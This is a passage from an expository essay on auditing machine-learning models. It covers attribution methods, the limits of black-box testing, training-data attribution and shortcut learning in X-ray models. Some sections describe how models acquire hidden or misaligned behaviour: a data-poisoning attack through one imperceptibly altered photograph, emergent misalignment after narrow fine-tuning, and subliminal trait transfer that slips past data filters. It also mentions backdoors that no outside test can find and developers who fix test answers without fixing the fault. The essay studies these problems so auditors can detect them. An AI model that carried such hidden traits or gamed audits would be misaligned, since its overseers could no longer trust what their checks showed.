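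The Catalan 30% and the COMPAS 44% are not directly comparable because the studies measured disagreement differently. Marx and colleagues searched every linear model within the tolerance for one that would reverse a given prediction, while Singh and Castillo counted disagreements among the 78 models they had found. Singh and Castillo also required that worse indicators never lower a prisoner's risk score, a rule like the ban on negative weights, and they suggest that this helped to limit the disagreement. Still, a small set of models need not badly understate the problem. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small but varied sets showed nearly as much ambiguity as roughly 2 million models.

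According to research that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews, disagreement between models that fit the same data disproportionately affects members of minority groups. How much it affects them when a person makes the final decision is less clear, because researchers have generally not tested whether differences between models change what human decision-makers do, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out.

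### Dividing the credit for a score

An operator that has chosen one model may still have to explain the model's outputs. One way is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. Several popular attribution methods, including SHAP, use a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

The rule needs a baseline, which here is the average of the two training files. This imaginary applicant has 1.5 on both indices, and the half-and-half model gives them a score of 1.5. The refused applicant has an income index of 2 and a postcode index of 0. Changing the baseline's income index from 1.5 to 2 raises the score to 1.75, so income contributes +0.25. Then changing the postcode index from 1.5 to 0 lowers the score to 1.0, so the postcode contributes −0.75. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all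 possible orders of making the changes.

In a weighted sum, the order in which the inputs are changed makes no difference, so each input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Order matters when inputs interact. If the score were income multiplied by postcode, changing income first would add 0.75, but changing it second would add nothing, because the score would stay at 0 once the postcode was 0. The Shapley value for income would be the average, 0.375.

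| | Income | Postcode | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half model | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Income-heavy model | +0.55 | +0.15 | +0.7 | 2.2 |

For the same person, postcode is the main reason for a refusal in one model and counts slightly in her favour in the other. Both attributions correctly describe their own models, but neither is evidence about how people in her area repay their loans. The two training files contain no such evidence that can be separated from income, because the indices never differed.

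Models can differ in this way even when all their outputs match. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction for every case in the data. Gender influenced the decisions of one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An auditor who compared their outputs on those data would have had no reason to prefer either.

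*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, argues that when inputs are collinear, no attribution method can rank them in a way that is faithful, complete and stable across equally good models. Collinear inputs rise and fall together, as income and postcode do in the lender's files. Postcode matters more than income in the half-and-half lending model and less in the income-heavy one, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one model or leave the two inputs unranked.

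### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

The baseline can make attributions misleading even when there is only one model. If we compare the refused applicant with someone who has 0 on both indices instead of 1.5, income now contributes +1.0 in the half-and-half model and postcode contributes 0, because her postcode index is the same as the baseline's. Yet a postcode index of 1 would raise her score to 1.5 and get her the loan, so an attribution of zero doesn't mean that an input has no effect.

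In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the method treats each input as though its function stood alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, are both complete and linear.

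The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one input changes within some range around its actual value. It makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously across that range and a little beyond it, and the baseline includes some values outside the range.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any way the user wants to test for within the range, and to follow straight-line segments that bend outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

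Under these assumptions, for any attribution and any behaviour within the range, some model has both. A bent version of the lending model illustrates this. It still adds half the income index, but its postcode part stays at 0 as the postcode index goes from 0 to 0.5, then climbs to 0.5 at an index of 1 and continues as before. It fits both training files and gives the refused applicant the same score of 1.0 and, with the training average as the baseline, the same postcode attribution of −0.75. Yet a postcode index of 0.5 would raise her score to 1.25 in the original model and leave it at 1.0 in the bent one. Nobody can tell from the attribution whether that change would raise her score.

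Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test that uses only an attribution to decide whether a model responds to an input. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it correctly identifies a model that does respond, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly identifies one that doesn't, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. They prove that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

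The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not establish that attributions are usually wrong. In practice, the training data or the learning method might exclude the troublesome models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by retraining ten networks for each of several standard data sets. They used the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method they tried was about as good as chance.

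Some methods are still reliable. If the model is a plain weighted sum, dividing an attribution of −0.75 by a distance of −1.5 gives the weight, 0.5. The slope of the output at the applicant's own values shows the effect of extremely small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with the input changed. For example, if the applicant wants to know what the model would output for a postcode index of 0.5, someone can enter 0.5 and run it.

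### Two ways to get the loan

Counterfactual explanations give that kind of answer, and the software that produces them usually looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the output. The half-and-half model yields two obvious counterfactuals for the refused applicant. She would have scored 1.5 and got the loan with either an income index of 3 or a postcode index of 1.

Both statements are true of the model, and producing them takes only black-box access. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares a step in income with a move to another area, which the formula does not specify. The statements also leave out how one change affects another. A higher income might let the applicant move, which would change both indices.

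Neither statement justifies using postcodes, since both would follow from the weight of 0.5 even if the lender had chosen it at random. To justify the weight, the lender would need evidence that postcode predicts repayment among people with the same income, and its two files contain none. It would also need an argument that it is fair to judge applicants by their neighbours. The lender should also explain why it didn't use the income-heavy model, which would have approved her.

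*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justifying the use of a model from two things an individual might want. One is recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. The other is to contest the old decision, which means demanding that someone revoke or review it. The income counterfactual may help with recourse, if she can raise her income. The postcode counterfactual is more useful for contesting the refusal, because it shows that her address alone made the difference. If the rules forbid lenders to consider addresses, that could be enough to start a review.

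An operator that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can therefore tell the applicant about her income and never mention her postcode, without saying anything false. Huang and Grote argue that she should be free to rely on any counterfactual that would have reversed the decision, even if it isn't the smallest. But checking them all takes a lot of work. A hiring model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race, so the auditor has to test combinations of characteristics. If each forbidden characteristic has one alternative, three characteristics give 7 combinations, including single changes, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model.

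### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor tests a system's overall failure rate by submitting n independently chosen cases, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is approximately 3/n. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so she can rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence.

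After 300 clean tests, she can say that the failure rate is below about 1%. She needs about 30,000 clean tests to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If one of those 30,000 tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and she would need about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to lower it to 1 in 10,000. Rare failures matter in a widely used system because one that handles 10 million requests a day and fails once in 10,000 would fail 1,000 times a day.

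The bound for each group depends on the number of tests from that group. If only 30 of the 300 tests involved applicants from a particular minority, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 10% for that minority, rather than 1%. The tests must also be independent, which 300 slightly altered copies of one application would not be. Someone must also be able to recognise each failure, which can be expensive if a specialist has to read every output.

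The bound's most serious restriction is that, like any measured error rate, it covers only cases like those in the test. The lender could run 30,000 applicants with equal indices through the half-and-half and income-heavy models and learn nothing about the woman with 2 and 0. In the single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how badly this can mislead an evaluator. One example is a self-driving car whose owner lives in a snowy region but whose test data contain hardly any snow.

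Suppose a condition occurs in 1 in 100,000 test cases but in 20% of cases in actual use. The model may fail every time the condition occurs or never, so its failure rate in use is either 20% or 0. An evaluator who draws 10,000 test cases has about a 10% chance of seeing the condition at all. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating the failure rate from those tests will be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average in the worst case. More tests of the same kind reduce this error very slowly. A few hundred cases from the snowy region would show which failure rate is correct, but the evaluator has to know she needs them.

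### Whether auditors need to see inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) start from the same difficulty in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A modern AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. She can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out failures altogether.

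They also raise objections that have little to do with the number of tests. An auditor who sees only the final output cannot tell whether the model is safe or whether a separate filter is blocking its bad answers. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, much as the two credit models made the same predictions for different reasons.

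White-box access allows more powerful searches. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, instead of trying changes blindly. She does this by using backpropagation again, but calculates the slopes for the inputs rather than the weights. She can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' political views. From outside, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access could let her test whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones at all. If they don't, the chatbot cannot be tailoring its answers to that difference.

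That example makes white-box access sound more conclusive than it usually is. A large language model's calculations probably do distinguish the two groups, but finding this doesn't tell the auditor whether the difference affects the answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly. Their case for better access is strong mainly because an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test.

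Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the results of the developer's own tests. This would help with the snow problem, since an auditor who could see how rarely snow appeared in the data would know to test for it. Developers object that their models or trade secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could use an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.

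*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on what black-box access can do. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the system would behave in practice. It also notes that auditors can use the same tests on any type of model and that black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since auditors need to run the system even when they have good documents, and running it does not show them what its developers knew.

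*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) connects the limits of outside testing with model multiplicity. It studies policies, which are rules for choosing a series of actions, and proves that under certain conditions the number of queries an auditor needs grows exponentially with a measure of how many different policies perform almost equally well. The result does not imply that every audit is this hard. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient outside test will find.

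Estimating an error rate to within a margin g ordinarily takes a number of cases proportional to 1/g², so halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model's owner does that work and the auditor checks a number of cases proportional only to 1/g. For a margin of one percentage point, the auditor checks on the order of 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The auditor doesn't have to trust the owner's figures, but she has to decide in advance how to generate the cases and what counts as a failure. The procedure verifies the owner's claimed error rate only for cases generated that way.

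## Experiments that vary the training data, their order and the starting point

An auditor who has a developer's training code and data still has to work out what a model will learn from them. Researchers can test how far this is possible by training a network, changing only the data, their order or the starting point, then training it again and comparing the two networks. Several of the best-known experiments predate 2025 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. More recent experiments on language models have produced stranger results.

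### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They trained several ordinary image networks on these labels without adjusting the settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception design with about 1.6 million weights, learned to give the assigned label for 100% of the training images. On test images it was right 9.78% of the time, about as often as someone guessing.

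With the true labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% accuracy in training, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. An auditor who had only the code and the final training accuracy could not tell the two networks apart. Training time would hardly help, since random labels lengthened it only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

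Anyone who opened the CIFAR-10 files would have noticed cats labelled as trucks, so inspecting the data reveals this problem even though inspecting the code does not. Inspecting the data is less informative when only some labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also randomised a share of the labels, and the networks still fitted all the labels perfectly, while the error on test images rose steadily with the share. A reviewer could estimate the share from a sample, but she would need test data to find out how much the wrong labels increased the error.

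The experiment also undermined a common explanation, that networks do well on new cases because their design or settings stop them from memorising. The same network could memorise random labels, yet it did well on new cases when trained on true ones. Techniques meant to discourage memorising raised its test accuracy from 85.75% to about 89%, so they helped but were not essential. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images, which can help or hurt when they later learn a real task. Ten years after the experiment, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses the result as a puzzle for theories of learning.

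### Starting weights and the order of examples

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, tested whether the width of the range used for random starting weights matters. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each on tasks that included naming the shapes in small computer-generated images. For layers of this size, the usual method drew weights between about −0.032 and 0.032, and their new method between about −0.055 and 0.055.

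| Images | Test error, narrower range | Test error, wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | 27.15% | 15.60% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.76% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.9% | 52.92% |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 70.58% | 68.57% |

Stein and Raidl compare the gap of nearly 12 percentage points on shapes with the 13.7 points by which the winners of the annual ImageNet competition improved between 2012 and 2017. This comparison makes the effect sound more general than it is, because the gap was about 3 points or less on the other images. The gap on shapes also depended on the activation function. The networks in the table used the hyperbolic tangent, but with a similar function that levels off more gradually, the two ranges gave almost the same error on shapes (16.27% and 16.06%).

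Five years later, He and colleagues showed in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) that the starting range can determine whether a network learns at all. In networks that use a different activation function, the rectifier, Glorot and Bengio's method shrinks the signal by a factor of √2 in every layer. The signal is then 128 times too weak after 14 layers, 2,048 times after 22 and 32,768 times after 30. They derived a range that keeps the signal steady and compared the two methods. With 14 layers, the error was almost the same (33.90% against 33.82%). With 22, both methods worked, though the new one began to reduce the error earlier. With 30, the network trained with the new method but stalled completely with the older one.

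So someone who knows the formula can predict from the code alone that the 30-layer network may stall. This is an exception to the idea that nobody can foresee how training will go. But she can use the formula to predict only whether training will start, and would need other evidence to know which patterns the network will learn.

The order of the examples matters too. Stein and Raidl describe a 2009 experiment by Bengio and colleagues, who trained a network first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The timing of the switch affected how well the network did on new images. In 2019, Hacohen and Weinshall found that the order also affects how fast a network learns. An auditor who receives the training data without their order is therefore missing one of the things that shaped the network.

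### One altered photograph

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) changed the training data in a way that nobody could see, whereas the differences between networks in the experiments above were visible in the code or the data. They trained an image classifier to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 photographs, then looked for a tiny alteration to one of them that would change the classifier's answers after retraining. They found it by calculating which change to the pixels would most increase the error on chosen test images.

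Koh and Liang altered one training photograph to change a classifier's answers on 30 pictures of Koh's dog. After retraining, the classifier changed its answer on 16 of them. Koh and Liang also targeted 591 test images one at a time. Altering one training photograph reversed the answer for 335 of these (57%), and altering ten reversed it for all but one. The alterations were so slight that the original and altered photographs would be identical if saved in ordinary 8-bit colour.

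A person who looked through the training photographs could not have predicted this. However, Koh and Liang searched for the alteration deliberately and retrained only the network's top layer. They expected the attack to be harder with more training examples. The photograph that affected the 16 pictures was also unusual, since it showed both a dog and a fish and was the one the classifier was least sure about. The change was tiny in the pixels but large in the network's last layer of internal features, so an auditor with white-box access might have detected it there.

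### The same code and data, with a different seed

Training runs can diverge without any tampering. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. They kept each system's code and data the same and varied only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The models from each system did about equally well on ordinary test data, as one would expect from the theory of model multiplicity.

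D'Amour and colleagues then gave the models stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. Such tests can compare results between groups, change one detail of an input when that detail should make no difference, or use data from different conditions, such as images from a different instrument. In every application the researchers studied, models that had looked interchangeable gave different results on these tests.

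They contrast this with a more familiar failure. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported that a skin-cancer model relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no reliable link to it elsewhere. A reviewer could notice the ink in the photographs and expect any model trained on them to use it. But D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their seed can rely on different shortcuts, so a reviewer cannot tell from the data which one a particular network will use.

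The auditor therefore has to repeat the stress tests whenever a developer retrains the system, even with the same code and data. She can also ask how many seeds the developer tried and why it chose the one behind the released model. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers can build in requirements for how a model should behave without necessarily losing accuracy on ordinary test data.

### Grokking, and what was happening inside

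Grokking is a network's sudden improvement on new cases, within a single training run, long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined the internal workings of a network that had grokked to find out why this happens (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 20 is 7, because the count starts again at 0 after 112. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these pairs correctly but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

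From the weights, they worked out that the finished network adds by rotation:

1. It turns each of the two numbers, a and b, into an angle on a circle and stores the angle's sine and cosine.
2. It combines these with school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the sine and cosine of the sum of the angles.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is highest when c is correct.
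4. It does all this at five different speeds of rotation and adds up the results. The five cosines peak together only at the correct answer.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five speeds, or frequencies, from the network's calculations, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, the network performed slightly better than it had with nothing removed.

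They could now go back through the training run and measure how strongly the network was using rotation at each point. Its use of rotation had been growing steadily since long before test accuracy rose. The network had first memorised its training pairs, then built up the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a setting that keeps pushing weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped during this phase, after the network had learned the general method.

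This is a good reply to Stein and Raidl, who count grokking among the surprises of training, because grokking is much less surprising once someone knows what to measure. But Nanda and colleagues learned what to measure by studying the finished network, so they explained this run afterwards and did not forecast it. The task also has a known mathematical solution that they could recognise in the weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of clock arithmetic, some of which have no such solution.

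*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) extends the explanation by describing how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that the delay becomes less marked when the network has to add more numbers at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier research which found that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different method for the same sums, so an auditor who understood one of these networks could not assume that the next one worked the same way.

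### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on narrow material such as insecure computer code, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A reviewer who read the fine-tuning data would have seen that the advice was bad and might have rejected it for that reason, but would have had little basis for predicting how the model would answer questions unrelated to money.

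Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across random seeds, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. These findings may be compatible, since an effect can appear in many kinds of model without appearing in every training run.

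Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Another model usually judges the answers in these experiments, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which scoring the same answers with a different judge or cut-off substantially changed the result. That work also found that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that controlling for the length of the answers removed most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier studies had reported after a little good training.

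Some evidence suggests that developers could predict the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning. This method requires white-box access to the original model, so a reviewer with only the fine-tuning data could not use it.

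Repairs can also make the problem harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes how Dubiński and colleagues tested three countermeasures that developers use. All three reduced the bad behaviour, but some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including some harmless prompts. An auditor who did not test those contexts could conclude that the repair had worked.

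### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer could at least see that something was wrong with the financial data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where a reviewer may see nothing wrong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers first give one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on those answers and ask it about animals. The student may now favour cats too, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

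*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central claim, but found that the effect's strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that some models do not show it at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two other studies from the same year that found it brittle. The effect appears most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same original model, so a trait that passes between copies of one model may not pass to a model from another developer.

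Filtering the data does not reliably stop a teacher model from passing its traits to a student model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and the researchers used keyword filters and two other models as judges to remove anything related to the trait. Two of the five traits still passed strongly to the student, two had weak effects and one had no significant effect. The researchers acknowledge that subtle differences in meaning may have slipped past the filters. They tested only one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and leave open whether traits that matter for safety would also pass.

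A student model can acquire a teacher's trait without training on text the teacher wrote. Aden-Ali and colleagues used a model with a trait only to select examples from existing data, and a student trained on those examples acquired the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had a student write its own answers while a judge model with a hidden trait scored them. They report that the student acquired the trait from the scores alone. Their setup resembles ordinary training with a reward model.

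This makes the origin of the data as important to an auditor as its content. A file of numbers may look harmless, but with a record of which model produced, selected or scored it, she could identify when a trait might have passed between models. The effect is strongest between related models, so she should look most closely at data from another version of the model that the developer is training.

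### Tracing an output back to its training data

An auditor usually starts from an output the model has already produced. Training-data attribution means looking for the training examples most responsible for that output. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Testing all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 retraining runs.

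Koh and Liang adapted a shortcut from statistics called the influence function, which estimates the result of removing an example without retraining. Suppose the lender uses a single weight, so that an applicant's score is the weight times her income index. It has files on ten past borrowers, all with an income index of 1. Nine have a target of 1 and one has a target of 2. The weight with the lowest loss is the average target, 1.1, so a new applicant with an income index of 2 scores 2.2. To estimate how much of that score is due to the unusual file, an auditor can take four steps:

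1. Find the slope of that file's own loss at the finished weight, which is 2 × (1.1 − 2) × 1 = −1.8.
2. Divide by the curvature of the average loss, a measure of how firmly all the files together hold the weight in place. It is 2 here, which gives −0.9.
3. Divide by the number of files. The result, −0.09, is the estimated change in the weight if the file had been missing.
4. Multiply by the new applicant's income index. Her score would fall by about 0.18, to 2.02.

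Retraining on the other nine files gives a weight of exactly 1 and a score of 2, so the estimate is off by 0.02.

The method can reveal things that the weights do not. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 20,000 patients and 127 facts about each. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test data. The weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 other facts had larger weights than being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient had influenced one of the mistakes, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

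This method is much harder to apply to large networks. The curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight. A million weights require a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The method also assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, which is seldom true of a network. Koh and Liang tested the method on a network that had only 2,616 weights and had not finished training. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removal was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

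That figure does not carry over to today's models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. It also calls methods that rely on repeated retraining infeasible even for models of moderate size. Retraining is the most rigorous check on an estimate, so it is difficult to find out how accurate the estimates are. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers therefore also judge attribution methods by whether they help with tasks such as choosing good training data. A method can pass that test and still be wrong about a particular output.

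With smaller models, researchers can better check an attribution method by retraining on many random subsets of the data and comparing the outputs with the method's predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one cause of lower accuracy in these methods. If a false claim appears in twenty documents, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the claim from the twenty together. Koh and Liang had earlier left open how to estimate the effect of a group of examples.

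Even without retraining, the amount of computation required limits what an auditor can do. An influence estimate needs a separate slope for every example it scores, which for a language model could mean processing an enormous body of text again. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reduced the computation by scoring at most five documents from each source. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes adjusting the model slightly towards an output and slightly away from it, then ranking the training examples by how much their loss changes. This avoids the table of curvatures, but the auditor still has to run every candidate document through both adjusted models.

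A high score can also mislead an auditor about why an example mattered. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pre-training data did not verify that the high-scoring examples had the property researchers were asking about. If a chatbot gives a rude answer about football, the top documents may score highly because they are about football rather than because they are rude. In a case of subliminal learning, a perfect method would correctly identify a list of number sequences, but the auditor still would not know what was wrong with them.

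Different attribution methods can also identify different training examples as influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer in a copyright dispute, for example, might prefer a method that gives the claimant's books a low score. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the methods before anyone has seen the results and reporting the results from every method.

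## Experiments on explanation tools and the people who use them

An auditor who cannot trace an output back to the training data can instead use tools that estimate which parts of an input mattered to the finished model. She would mainly want these tools to reveal shortcuts, such as the surgeons' ink marks that misled the skin-cancer model. Some of the best-documented shortcuts are in models that read chest X-rays.

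### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

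They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together scored 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from NIH alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

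A model can do better on two groups combined than on either one when pneumonia is much more common in one of them. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other images came from the NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can therefore rank most pairs correctly without examining the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

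Networks easily recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It picked up on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark left or right, but covering them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

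This shows only that the pneumonia network could have used a patient's hospital to make its predictions. To test whether networks do so, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
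|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network that scored highest at the training hospitals scored lowest in Indiana, so an auditor who tested only on data from the training hospitals would have chosen the worst of the five for Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the two columns differ widely in every row except the balanced one.

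Training a separate model for each hospital might not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only when they later looked through the images themselves that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that one of them stored its images with the colours inverted.

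### Swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many groups had published early in the pandemic. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, and the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The detectors did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

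To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. A saliency map colours each pixel according to how much of the output is attributed to it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

The researchers then checked the maps by editing X-rays. They swapped the markers between a positive image and a negative one. This divided the detector's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which changed the output far less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds.

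The maps only helped the researchers decide where to look, but changing the markers and observing the result gave strong evidence that the detectors used them.

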